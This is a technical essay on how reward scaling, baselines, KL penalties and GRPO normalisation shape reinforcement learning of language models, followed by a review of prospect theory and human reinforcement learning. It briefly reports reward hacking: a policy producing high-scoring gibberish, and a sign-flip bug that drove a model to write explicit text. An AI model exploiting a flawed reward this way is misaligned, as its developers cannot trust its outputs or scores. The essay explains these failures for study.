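A program can avoid the question of scale altogether by ignoring how large the returns are and using only their order. *Evolution strategies* often work like this. The program makes many slightly altered copies of a policy, runs each for an episode, ranks the copies by their returns, and moves the policy's weights towards the copies with high ranks. Researchers at OpenAI trained agents for Atari games and simulated robots this way in 2017. Squaring positive returns, taking their logarithms or multiplying them by a million makes no difference to the ranks. (Squaring the single rewards still can, since it may change which return is larger.)

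This protection has a price when returns depend on chance. Suppose five copies follow a safe policy that always scores 10, and five follow a risky one that scores 30 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. The risky policy is better on average, with a mean of 12. In a typical round, two of its copies score 30 and three score 0:

| Copies | Returns | Ranks (0 = worst) | Mean return | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
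| Safe | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 10 | 5 |
| Risky | 0, 0, 0, 30, 30 | 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 | 12 | 4 |

Ranking moves the weights towards the safe policy. It would do the same if the prize were 3,000 instead of 30, even though the risky policy would then have a mean reward of 1,200. Stretching the rewards doesn't change their ranks because ranks contain no information about the gaps between rewards, which matter when outcomes are uncertain.

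The program can recover some of this information by averaging before it ranks. If each copy runs for two episodes, a risky copy averages at least 15 unless it fails both times, so it beats a safe copy with probability 1 − 0.6², or 64%. With enough episodes per copy, the program ranks the copies by their true means, though each extra episode takes computing time. Ranking the true means is harmless for the same reason as squaring expected utilities after calculating them.

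Sometimes rewards can only be ranked. A doctor may be sure that "cured" is better than "improved" and "improved" better than "unchanged" without having numbers for any of them. Researchers call these problems decision processes with *ordinal rewards*, and comparing policies in them requires a method that doesn't use a mean.

One way is to prefer the policy that is more likely to give the better outcome when both are tried. By this rule, the safe policy beats the risky one 60% of the time. However, the rule can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose a third policy scores 20 with probability 0.6 and −5 otherwise. It beats the safe policy 60% of the time, but the risky policy beats it 64% of the time, because the risky policy wins whenever it scores 30 and also when it scores 0 and the third policy scores −5. These preferences violate transitivity, so no assignment of numbers to the policies can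 represent them.

Percentiles avoid this circularity. The median, which Stevens considered suitable for ordinal scales, is 10 for the safe policy and 0 for the risky one, so it favors the safe policy. The 75th percentile favors the risky policy, at 30 compared with 10. The designer therefore has to choose a percentile, and that choice determines how much risk the agent takes.

The computer scientist Paul Weng proposed in 2011 to compare every policy with the same fixed reference. Suppose a safe policy always scores 10, and a risky one scores 30 with 40% probability and 0 otherwise. The safe policy always beats a reference that always scores 5 and never beats one that always scores 20, while the risky policy beats either reference 40% of the time. Each outcome is assigned its probability of beating the reference, and the agent maximises the average of these probabilities. For outcomes of 0,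 10 and 30, the probabilities are 0, 1 and 1 with the first reference, and 0, 0 and 1 with the second. They are utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, so a designer who picks a reference also picks the gaps between outcomes.

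## Policy gradients and the training of language models

Q-learning estimates how good each action is and picks actions by those estimates. *Policy gradient* methods, which developers use to train language models, adjust the policy directly. The program tries an action, observes the return, and changes the action's probability in proportion to the return. In the simplest version, a positive return makes the action more likely and a negative return makes it less likely. Adding the same constant to every return does not change the average update, even though it can change the sign of individual returns.

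### What a baseline changes

A policy gives each action a probability π(a), which depends on adjustable parameters such as the weights of a network. The oldest policy gradient method, REINFORCE, samples an action and changes the parameters in proportion to

R × ∇log π(a),

where R is the return and ∇log π(a) is the direction that raises the logarithm of the action's probability fastest. The average of these updates points in the direction that raises the expected return fastest.

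A *baseline* b is a number that the program subtracts from the return before the update, so that R becomes R − b. On average, this contributes −b times

Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = ∇ Σ π(a) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities always sum to 1, so they can't all rise at once, and updates that push up every sampled action equally cancel out on average. The proof works for any baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled action, so the baseline can differ from state to state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that practitioners usually use a learned estimate of the state's value. Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change the best policy when episodes can end, but subtracting a baseline can't, because the baseline is used only in the update.

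The noise in the updates behaves differently. Suppose a robot chooses between actions A and B with equal probability, and its only parameter is the difference between their *logits*, the scores that a network converts into probabilities. Then ∇log π is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B.

| Rewards for A and B | Update after A | Update after B | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
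| 101, 100 | 50.5 | −50 | 0.25 | about 2,525 |
| 0.5, −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

With rewards of 101 for A and 100 for B, each try pushes the robot strongly towards the action it just took, and the push is very slightly stronger for A. That difference would show over enough tries, but at a learning rate of 0.1, a single try of B changes the logit difference by −5, after which the robot picks A less than 1% of the time. With rewards of 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, every try moves the logit difference 0.025 towards A. Two learners with the same average update can therefore learn very different policies unless their steps are small.

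The variance is a quadratic function of b. *DORA* (2026), which describes a training system for language models, gives the constant that minimises it:

b\* = E[R‖S‖²] / E[‖S‖²], where S = ∇log π(a).

The best baseline, b\*, is the average return weighted by the squared size of each action's gradient, and it can be far from the plain average. If the robot already picks A with probability 0.9, and the rewards are 1 for A and 0 for the other action, the average reward is 0.9 but b\* is 0.1. The variance is 0 with b\*, 0.0009 with no baseline, and 0.0576 with the average reward, so subtracting the average makes the variance 64 times larger than using no baseline. Calculating b\* requires the size of the gradient for every sample, which *DORA* calls generally impractical for language models. Most programs still use some kind of average, since it removes a large offset.

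A baseline also affects which samples lead to an update. *Zero Collapse* (2026) studies tasks in which the return drops abruptly to 0 once the policy crosses a threshold. Without a baseline, an action with a return of 0 produces no update, so the agent doesn't learn from crossing the threshold. With a positive baseline, the same action becomes less likely. In the paper's experiments, the baseline kept the agent in the high-reward region more consistently, though it didn't prevent failures at a higher learning rate. It made much less difference when the program adapted its step size automatically.

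### Reward models and their free constants

A language model writes an answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the usual form of training, the whole answer receives a single reward at the end, so the answer can be treated as one action. The reward may come from a program that checks the answer, or from a *reward model*, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer.

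Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained an early reward model by asking people to pick the best of four texts. With two texts, their formula becomes the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability that someone prefers text A to text B is

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

How often people choose answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) − r(B). A difference of 1 means that people choose A 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means 88%. People's inconsistency fixes the scale of the scores, just as an agent's mistakes let an observer measure the gaps between its Q-values. But the scores would fit the data equally well if we added 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt and subtracted 3 from the score of every answer to another. So a score of 4 for a poem and 1 for a recipe, written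 for different prompts, doesn't mean that the poem is better.

Ziegler and colleagues first asked labelers to rate texts from 1 to 10. Two good labelers often ranked texts in nearly the same order but gave them different scores, and ratings drifted during training as labelers got used to the model's newer texts. The ratings were little better than an ordinal scale, and the team found comparisons almost as useful.

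The team then normalised the reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over all prompts together. This applied the same shift and scaling to every prompt, so it did not remove each prompt's own constant. The constants do no harm as long as the reward model scores all the answers to a prompt. However, the team also gave a fixed score of −1 to any text that had no sentence or line break in the required range. If ordinary answers to some prompt scored −2, that penalty would have rewarded breaking the rule, and the normalisation does not prevent this.

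### The KL penalty

A reward model is reliable only for texts similar to those it learned from. Without any restraint, the policy of Ziegler and colleagues found high-scoring gibberish, including the phrase "easily easily easily!" They therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model:

r(answer) − β × log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer)),

where π_ref is the original model's probability. The average of the logarithm is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is never negative, and it is 0 only if the two sets are the same.

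The best policy for this objective has a simple form. Let π\*(answer) be π_ref(answer) × e^(r/β), divided by the sum Z of these products over all answers so that the probabilities add up to 1. For any policy π, rearranging the terms gives

expected reward − β × KL(π, π_ref) = β log Z − β × KL(π, π\*).

The policy affects only the last term, which is best when π equals π\*. Adding a constant c to the reward of every answer multiplies every product by e^(c/β), and dividing by Z cancels this factor. The free constants of the reward model therefore have no effect on the best policy, even if they differ for every prompt.

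The scale of the rewards does affect the best policy. Only the ratio r/β appears in the formula, so doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving β, as with the entropy temperature. Suppose three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the original model finds them equally likely, and β is 1. The best policy gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the designer raises the top reward to 4, the order stays the same but the top answer's probability rises to 0.94.

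Ziegler and colleagues sometimes set a target for the KL divergence and adjusted β automatically to reach it, much as later versions of soft actor-critic adjust the temperature. Their rule could raise β by at most 2% per update, so after a tenfold increase in the rewards, β would have taken at least 117 updates to increase tenfold as well.

### Best-of-n selection

A developer can also use a reward model without changing the language model. In *best-of-n* selection, the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score. For the three equally likely answers above and n = 3, the program keeps the top answer with probability 1 − (2/3)³, or about 0.70. This probability is the same for rewards of 2, 1 and 0 as for 4, 1 and 0, because it depends only on the order of the rewards.

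Best-of-n selection needs only the order of the scores, because the program picks from answers that have already been generated and scored. Training with a KL penalty instead selects a lottery over answers. It trades a higher probability of the top answer against the resulting increase in divergence, so the result depends on how much better the top answer is. In best-of-n selection, n plays the role of β. A larger n selects more strongly, but the strength of selection at any given n does not depend on the size of the differences between scores.

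### The reversed sign

Ziegler and colleagues were training a model to continue stories in a positive tone when a code change accidentally multiplied the rewards by −1. They write that this alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. As a result, the model sought the lowest scores while staying close to natural language. In the formula for the best policy, e^(r/β) had in effect become e^(−r/β), which for rewards of 2, 1 and 0 gives the worst answer a probability of 0.67.

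Labelers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, whatever its tone. The language model soon wrote only such text, even when a story opened innocently. People rated its output throughout training, and with each low rating the reward model got better at identifying text to avoid, which the language model then learned to write. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggested that any labeler should be able to stop a training run, as Toyota workers can stop an assembly line.

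The rewards originally had a mean of about 0, so roughly half of them were negative both before and after the bug. Negative rewards as such therefore did not cause the incident.

### How GRPO normalises rewards

Many developers now train reasoning models with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which a team at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Older methods learn a separate network to supply the baseline. GRPO instead samples a group of G answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another. As *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) sets out, each answer's *advantage*, the number that replaces the return in the update, is

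(its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If one of four answers is correct, rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Rewards of 1, −1, −1 and −1 give the same advantages, and so does any other pair of values, as long as the correct answer gets the higher one.

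The group mean includes the answer's own reward, so this baseline depends slightly on the sampled action. If only the mean is subtracted, this dependence multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/G, which makes it smaller without changing its direction.

If all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) uses this to analyse models that reward themselves for agreeing with their own majority answer. With raw rewards, a unanimous group reinforces its answer, but after subtracting the mean, only split groups have any effect. In ordinary training, most groups for very hard and very easy prompts have no effect. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail every attempt in 92% of groups of eight. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak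 Supervision?*, therefore kept only problems that their model solved at least once and at most 15 times in 16 attempts.

### Dividing by the spread

Subtracting the mean reward is an ordinary baseline, but dividing by the standard deviation is more controversial. For a single prompt the division is harmless, and *SocialRL* (2026), which applies GRPO to conversations, shows that in large groups it only rescales the update, as a different learning rate would. But the standard deviation varies between prompts, so no single learning rate would have the same effect on all of them.

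Zichen Liu and colleagues raised this objection in 2025 and proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves the division out. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the standard deviation of its rewards is √(p(1 − p)). That is 0.5 for a problem it solves half the time and about 0.1 for one it solves 1% of the time, so GRPO multiplies the update for the first by 2 and for the second by 10. In large groups, the updates then follow the gradient of

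the average of 2 arcsin √p over all problems,

instead of the average of p. Both rise with p, so the two goals agree about any single problem. They can disagree when improving on one problem makes the model worse at another. Suppose a change would raise one success rate from 50% to 60% and lower another from 10% to 2%. The average success rate would go up, but the average of 2 arcsin √p would go down. It is the same mistake as squaring utilities before averaging them. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) likewise concludes that the expected GRPO update generally differs from the policy gradient of the original objective.

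*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends dividing by the standard deviation of rewards, which it treats as a learning rate that adapts to each prompt. The paper proves that the division speeds up convergence under certain assumptions. It also predicts that the division helps while prompts differ a lot in difficulty, but helps little once only a few similar prompts remain. These results can hold even if the division slightly changes the objective, since a method can converge faster to a slightly different objective.

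Dividing by the standard deviation also removes emphasis that a designer has added on purpose. If she multiplies all rewards for medical questions by ten, their standard deviation also grows tenfold, and GRPO computes the same advantages as before. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* points out that subtracting the mean without dividing preserves such a factor. Because of the division, doubling the rewards also no longer has the same effect as halving β when GRPO adds the KL penalty separately from the advantages, as it usually does.

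More dangerously, the division magnifies differences that a designer meant to be small. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes agents that received a small extra reward for predicting what would happen next. When every attempt at a task failed, this bonus accounted for most of the difference between attempts, and GRPO scaled that difference up to the size of an ordinary reward difference. For example, if four failed attempts received bonuses of 0.01, 0, 0 and 0, the first would get an advantage of 1.73, the same as a single success among four attempts. Reducing the bonus to 0.001 would barely help, because the division cancels the bonus's scale. The paper reports advantages with magnitudes of 5 to 9, which were possible because its program pooled many single steps when normalising. According to the paper's title, the agents collapsed.

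When an answer has several rewards, the order in which they are summed and normalised matters too. *MemCalib* (2026), a paper on how language models use stored memories, contrasts GRPO, which sums the rewards and normalises the total, with a variant called GDPO, which normalises each reward first. If correctness varies by 1 and a style score varies by 10, GRPO mostly trains style. GDPO gives the two about equal weight, regardless of their original scales. A designer who wants style to count ten times as much has to apply that weight after normalising.

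### Rewards per token and the length of answers

Adding a constant to the reward for each answer doesn't change which answers the model should prefer, but adding a constant for each token can. The model decides when to stop, so each answer is an episode whose length depends on the policy. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the designer adds 0.001 per token. A correct answer of 100 tokens then earns 1.1, and a wrong one of 2,000 tokens earns 2. If the designer instead subtracts 0.01 per token, a correct answer of 400 tokens earns −3, and the model does better by stopping after one token.

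The KL penalty is also a sum over tokens, but it doesn't have this effect. If all rewards are equal, the best policy under the penalty is the original model, with its original distribution of lengths.

Standard GRPO contains a less obvious link between length and reward, which Liu and colleagues also criticised. It divides each answer's contribution to the update by the number of tokens in the answer. The average update then follows the gradient of the expected value of

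(r − b) / length,

if b is held fixed. Now the baseline does change the objective. With b = 0.25, a correct answer counts for 0.0075 if it has 100 tokens and 0.00075 if it has 1,000, so the model should keep correct answers short. A wrong answer counts for −0.0025 at 100 tokens and only −0.00025 at 1,000, so if the model is going to be wrong it should be wrong at length. With b = 0 the second incentive disappears, and with b = 1 the first one does. The proof that baselines are harmless fails because the length is part of the action. Dr. GRPO drops this division as well.

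### Training on wrong answers alone

If adding a constant to every reward makes no difference to the average update, a model should be able to learn from its failures alone. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, only correct answers update the model. Subtracting 1 from each reward gives 0 and −1, so only wrong answers update it. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two schemes on mathematics problems, with advantage normalisation switched off because it would have made every update 0.

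The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already had extensive training in mathematics. Pass@k is the percentage of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct.

| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
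| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Weighted (0.1 and −1) | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

With one try per problem, training on wrong answers alone did about as well as GRPO. The difference was larger at 256 tries, where training on correct answers alone made the model worse than it was before training. AIME has only 30 problems, so 53.3 and 50.0 are one problem apart, but the drop from 96.9 to 91.2 on MATH is harder to explain by chance. A second model, Qwen3-4B, showed the same pattern more strongly and didn't improve at all when trained only on correct answers.

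The success of negative training is less surprising than the title suggests. The probabilities of correct and wrong answers sum to 1, so maximising the first is the same goal as minimising the second. The difference between the models that the two runs produced still needs explaining.

Zhu and colleagues' explanation starts from what a single update does to the alternatives. Suppose a model has two correct answers, A and B, with probability 0.4 each, and a wrong answer C with probability 0.2. Multiplied by the learning rate, the changes to the logits are:

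| Sampled answer | Reward 1 or 0: change to A, B, C | Reward 0 or −1: change to A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, −0.4, −0.2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.4, 0.6, −0.2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| C | 0, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.4, −0.8 |
| Average | 0.08, 0.08, −0.16 | 0.08, 0.08, −0.16 |

Positive and negative updates have the same average, as the theory requires. But each positive update raises whichever of A and B the model happened to write, at the expense of the other. Once one is ahead, the model writes it more often and its lead tends to grow. Negative updates raise both equally here, and they stop when the model no longer makes mistakes. A model that keeps several ways of solving a problem is more likely to succeed at least once in 256 tries. So the difference in Pass@256 is consistent with a difference in noise, and negative rewards need not carry a special kind of information.

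Implementation details may also have contributed. Zhu and colleagues' losses divide by the length of the answer, so their two runs didn't have quite the same average update. They also used *clipping*, which stops an update once an answer's probability has changed by more than a set fraction and treats positive and negative advantages differently. Rahman and colleagues repeated the comparison on science questions without dividing by length, and always with fresh answers from the current model, which reduces the effects of clipping. With 8 training problems and with 1,024, both one-sided versions did about as well at Pass@1 as standard GRPO. Rahman and colleagues note that this contrasts with Zhu and colleagues' findings, though those differences had also been small at Pass@1.

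Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested three models and got less encouraging results. Training on both correct and wrong answers worked better than training on either alone. Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess without reasoning when it trained only on correct answers, and drifted into garbled text when it trained only on wrong ones. A distilled model, which had learned from the outputs of a stronger one, got worse in both cases. Zhu and colleagues also saw performance decline after hundreds of steps of training only on wrong answers, and they had tested only Qwen models. Negative updates make a wrong answer less likely, but the model's existing tendencies determine what replaces it, so the method works well only if those tendencies are good.

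In Tang and colleagues' runs, answers grew shorter with positive training and longer with negative training. By their explanation, positive updates favour the most efficient route to a correct answer, while negative updates suppress errors without encouraging brevity. Dividing by length would push answer lengths in the same directions.

Combining rewards for correct answers with penalties for wrong ones seems to work best. Zhu and colleagues' weighted version gives 0.1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, which is the same as multiplying rewards of 1 and −1 by 0.55 and then subtracting 0.45. Tang and colleagues found that the ratio between the weights on correct and wrong answers mattered much more than their size, and got their best results when correct answers had half the weight of wrong ones. When a reward can take only two values, choosing this ratio amounts to choosing a baseline.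 *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026) also describes reweighting wrong answers and moving the baseline as closely related in this case.

Other follow-ups look at the content of wrong answers. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning, on the view that a model learns more from these than from obvious nonsense. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) trains models to imitate wrong reasoning, which raises its probability, and reports better performance on unfamiliar kinds of problems. Wrong answers can evidently contain useful steps, but the improvement can't come from negative reinforcement, because the update has a positive sign.

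### Answers from an older policy

The proof that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged assumes that the current policy produced the answers. Large training systems often break this assumption because some computers generate answers with an older version of the model while others update it. Suppose the older version chose between A and B with equal probability, and the current one picks A with probability 0.9. The average of ∇log π over the old answers is 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = −0.4, not 0. Subtracting a baseline b therefore adds 0.4b to the average update. Raising the baseline pushes the model further from the older version, and lowering it has the opposite effect.

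Researchers at Meta have used this deliberately in a method called AsymRE, which sets the baseline slightly below the average reward. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that lowering the baseline is the same as adding a term that makes the model imitate the older version's answers. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) finds that it makes the learner more pessimistic about answers that the data don't cover. (*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) writes the offset with the opposite sign and describes it as a bias towards wrong answers.)

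Negative updates cause a problem when a model trains on old answers, because they can keep lowering the logarithm of an answer's probability without limit, whereas positive updates fade as the probability approaches 1. This does little harm when the model learns from fresh answers, since it rarely writes an answer that it has made unlikely. Old data still contains that answer, so training keeps lowering its probability. *ASymPO* (2026) traces instability in systems that train on old answers to positive and negative updates that no longer balance, even though the advantages in each group still sum to 0.

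*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) found an early sign of collapse in tokens with a negative advantage whose probability had fallen to less than a ten-thousandth of what it was when the model generated them. Leaving those tokens out of the update did not prevent the collapse. Most of the damage came from the tokens after them, which were still used to train the model on how to continue text it was now very unlikely to write.

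## How people and animals treat gains and losses

People tend to judge an outcome by how it differs from a *reference point*, often what they already have, and anything below that point feels like a loss. Few employees, for example, would be indifferent between a bonus for good work and a fine for bad work, even if their final pay were the same. In the standard theory, by contrast, −1 is simply the number 1 below 0. Losses also seem to stay in memory. In *Behavior in motivational conflicts is determined by magnitude of potential outcomes* (2025), players of a game won significantly more coins than they lost, but overestimated both how often they had lost coins and how many.

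### Prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made the reference point central to *prospect theory*, their 1979 account of how people actually choose under risk. The theory assigns a value to each gain or loss, rather than to the person's final wealth. Collins, in *Kahneman and Tversky’s “debatable” loss aversion assumption*, describes the resulting curve, which flattens out in both directions from the reference point and is steeper for losses than for gains. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated its shape from the choices of 25 graduate students:

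v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x,

v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x.

Because the exponent is below 1, doubling an amount multiplies its value by only 1.84. Losing an amount counts 2.25 times as much as winning it, and this factor, usually written λ, measures *loss aversion*. The full theory also replaces probabilities with weights, but the calculations below omit this step.

Suppose someone must choose between losing 100 for certain and a 50% chance of losing 200. Then suppose we add 200 to every outcome.

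| Choice | Value of the sure option | Value of the gamble | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 100, or a 50% chance of losing 200 | −129 | −119 | Gamble |
| Win 100, or a 50% chance of winning 200 | 57.5 | 53 | Sure option |

This doesn't yet contradict expected utility theory, because the 200 is money, not utility, and someone who is 200 richer may reasonably take different risks. In a 1979 experiment, Kahneman and Tversky ruled out this explanation by giving two groups choices with the same final amounts. They asked the first group to imagine that they had received 1,000 and could either take another 500 or have a 50% chance of another 1,000, and 84% took the 500. They asked the second group to imagine that they had received 2,000 and had to either lose 500 or take a 50% chance of losing 1,000, and 69% gambled. Both groups were choosing between 1,500 for certain and an even chance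 of 1,000 or 2,000.

The flattening of the curve causes this reversal by making people cautious about gains and bold about losses. Loss aversion isn't the cause, because if λ were 1 instead of 2.25, the two losses in the table would have values of −57.5 and −53, and the gamble would still be better. Loss aversion matters when a gamble mixes gains and losses. An even chance of winning or losing 100 has a value of (57.5 − 129.5)/2 = −36, so the person refuses it, and would need a prize of about 251 to accept.

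The sign of the *value* is still a convention in these examples, as it is for any utility. Doubling every gain and loss doesn't change which option is preferred, because it multiplies all the values by 1.84. But the amount of money at which the curve bends is fixed. Under this formula, then, money measured from the reference point behaves like a quantity on a ratio scale.

*Loss avoidance during social interactions* (2025) distinguishes two traits that researchers have often conflated: loss aversion, where utility falls faster below zero than it rises above it, and *loss avoidance*, a fixed "utility fine" on any loss, whatever its size. The sign of the outcome plays a more direct role in loss avoidance. Someone with only this trait would strongly resist losing the first dollar, but would mind losing the next one no more than they would enjoy winning one.

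### The dispute over loss aversion

Prospect theory included loss aversion in 1979, but the evidence for it came later. Collins quotes the psychologist Eldad Yechiam, who points out that Kahneman and Tversky had reported no experiments supporting it at the time.

Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates of the loss-aversion coefficient λ from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.10. Many researchers accept a figure of about 2. *A unifying account of loss aversion and loneliness* (2026) suggests that loss aversion evolved because an injury or a loss of resources may have harmed our ancestors more than a comparable gain would have helped them.

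Other reviews found less loss aversion. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) lists a review of 33 studies of consumers' brand choices, with estimates of 1.49 and 1.73, and a review of 17 studies of financial lotteries, with an estimate of 1.31. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) reports that a 2025 re-analysis of Brown and colleagues' data, which Yechiam co-wrote, found a λ of only 1.07 for lotteries with gains and losses of equal size and no ordering. Since 1.955 and 1.07 come from the same collection of studies, the dispute is largely about which experiments test loss aversion fairly.

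The range of amounts in an experiment can strongly affect whether people show loss aversion. Walasek and Stewart found loss aversion when gains went up to $40 and losses only up to $20, but not when both had the same range. In the first case, $20 was the largest loss but only a middling gain, so people may be comparing each amount with the others they have seen. A retest listed in FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, a record of replications, had similar results. It reproduced an earlier finding of loss aversion with the original procedure, but found none for small amounts in five studies, with 2,001 participants, that used symmetric gains and losses in random order.

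Yechiam (2018) argues that losses beyond some size have further consequences, such as not being able to pay the rent, so it is rational to give them extra weight. A person can be very careful about such losses without having a kink at zero in their utility function.

Individuals can also differ widely from the average. *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* (Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues, 2026) reports two laboratory experiments that measured attitudes to gains and losses in 1,524 participants. About three quarters were loss-averse, and about one quarter were *gain-seeking*, meaning that gains counted for more than losses of the same size. The paper also cites a study that found up to 59% gain-seeking behaviour in the general population. So although λ = 2 may be a fair average for many experiments, it is a poor assumption about any particular person.

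Campos-Mercade and colleagues also tested where the reference point lies. In one experiment, participants decided how many lines of blurry Greek text to transcribe. They had a 50% chance of earning $0.20 per line. Otherwise they would receive a fixed $20 or nothing, however much they had done. The chance of the $20 was 45% in the "high" condition and 5% in the "low" condition. Extra work earns the same in both conditions, so under the standard theory people should do the same amount of work in each. But if people compare their pay with what they expected, someone who had a good chance of $20 may experience a smaller wage as a loss, and work more to reduce it.

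As the theory predicts, more loss-averse people responded more strongly to a change in expectations, both in this experiment and in a second one on exchanging goods. The theory also predicts that gain-seeking people will respond in the opposite direction, but on average they did so in only one of the two experiments. Expectations therefore seem to move the reference point, though they don't explain everything the participants did.

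### Learning on a relative scale

People learn to avoid losses about as well as they learn to seek gains. If they learned from rewards as a simple program does, they should find it harder to learn to avoid losses. Someone who has learned to seek gains keeps receiving them, but someone who has learned to avoid losses mostly receives 0, which gives little reason to repeat the successful action.

In *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning*, Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues (2015) proposed that people compare each outcome with the average for their situation. In their experiment, symbols came in fixed pairs, and participants repeatedly chose one symbol from a pair. In a gain pair, one symbol won 50 cents with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25. In a loss pair, the symbols lost 50 cents with the same two probabilities. For some pairs, participants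 saw only the result of the symbol they chose, and for others they also saw what the other symbol would have given.

A gain pair is worth 25 cents on average, and a loss pair is worth −25 cents. Relative to those averages, avoiding a loss is worth 0 − (−25) = +25 cents, the same as winning 50 cents in a gain pair (50 − 25 = +25). Consistent with this, participants learned equally well from both kinds of pair, and a model that subtracted a learned average fitted their choices better than one that did not. The model with the subtraction also gave a better fit to activity in the brain regions that track value.

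After the learning phase, participants chose between symbols from different pairs, with no feedback. The worse symbol of a gain pair was worth 12.5 cents, and the better symbol of a loss pair was worth −12.5 cents. Subtracting each pair's average changes these values to −12.5 and +12.5. When participants had seen both results during learning, they chose the loss pair's better symbol more often, although it loses money. They still chose the better symbol of a gain pair more often than the better symbol of a loss pair, although full subtraction would give these two symbols the same value. Their values therefore lay between the absolute and the relative scale.

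Subtracting each pair's average does not distort comparisons within the pair, just as a baseline that differs from prompt to prompt does not distort comparisons within a prompt. The participants made mistakes when they compared symbols from pairs with different averages.

In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018) added a second adjustment, *range adaptation*, in which people judge an amount relative to the range of amounts on offer. Their 60 participants learned about pairs of options in which they could win or lose either €1 or €0.10. In a fully relative model, the better result in any pair counts as 1 and the worse one as 0, whether the choice is between winning €1 and nothing or between nothing and losing €0.10. The best-fitting model overall used a weighted mixture of this scale and the actual amounts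 in euros. The table shows the values this mixed model would learn if both scales had equal weight.

| Symbol | Average payoff (€) | Relative value | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins €1 with probability 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Wins €1 with probability 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Wins €0.10 with probability 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Wins €0.10 with probability 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
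| Loses €0.10 with probability 0.25 | −0.025 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Loses €0.10 with probability 0.75 | −0.075 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Loses €1 with probability 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Loses €1 with probability 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The mixture always ranks the symbols within a pair correctly. It also makes learning easier when the amounts are small, because the gap in value between the two symbols offering €0.10 gains grows from 0.05 to 0.27. Participants still did somewhat better with large amounts, but the difference was smaller than a model using the actual euros would predict.

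The errors appeared again when Bavard and colleagues had participants choose between symbols from different pairs. Participants chose the better symbol from the €0.10 gain pair in 71% of the comparisons that included it, and the worse symbol from the €1 gain pair in only 41%, even though the latter was worth more than three times as much. They also chose the better €0.10 loss symbol more often than the worse €0.10 gain symbol. (The paper prints the two percentages, 42 and 56, in an order that contradicts this description.) Participants who understood the task's structure better relied more on relative values, which suggests that the errors did not come from confusion about the task.

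The evidence for range adaptation comes mainly from this final test. In the learning phase alone, a model in which €1 feels like less than ten times €0.10 fitted the choices about as well as range adaptation did. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (2023) attributes the effect of context on how people value options to rewards they generate for themselves, rather than to a rescaling of the money.

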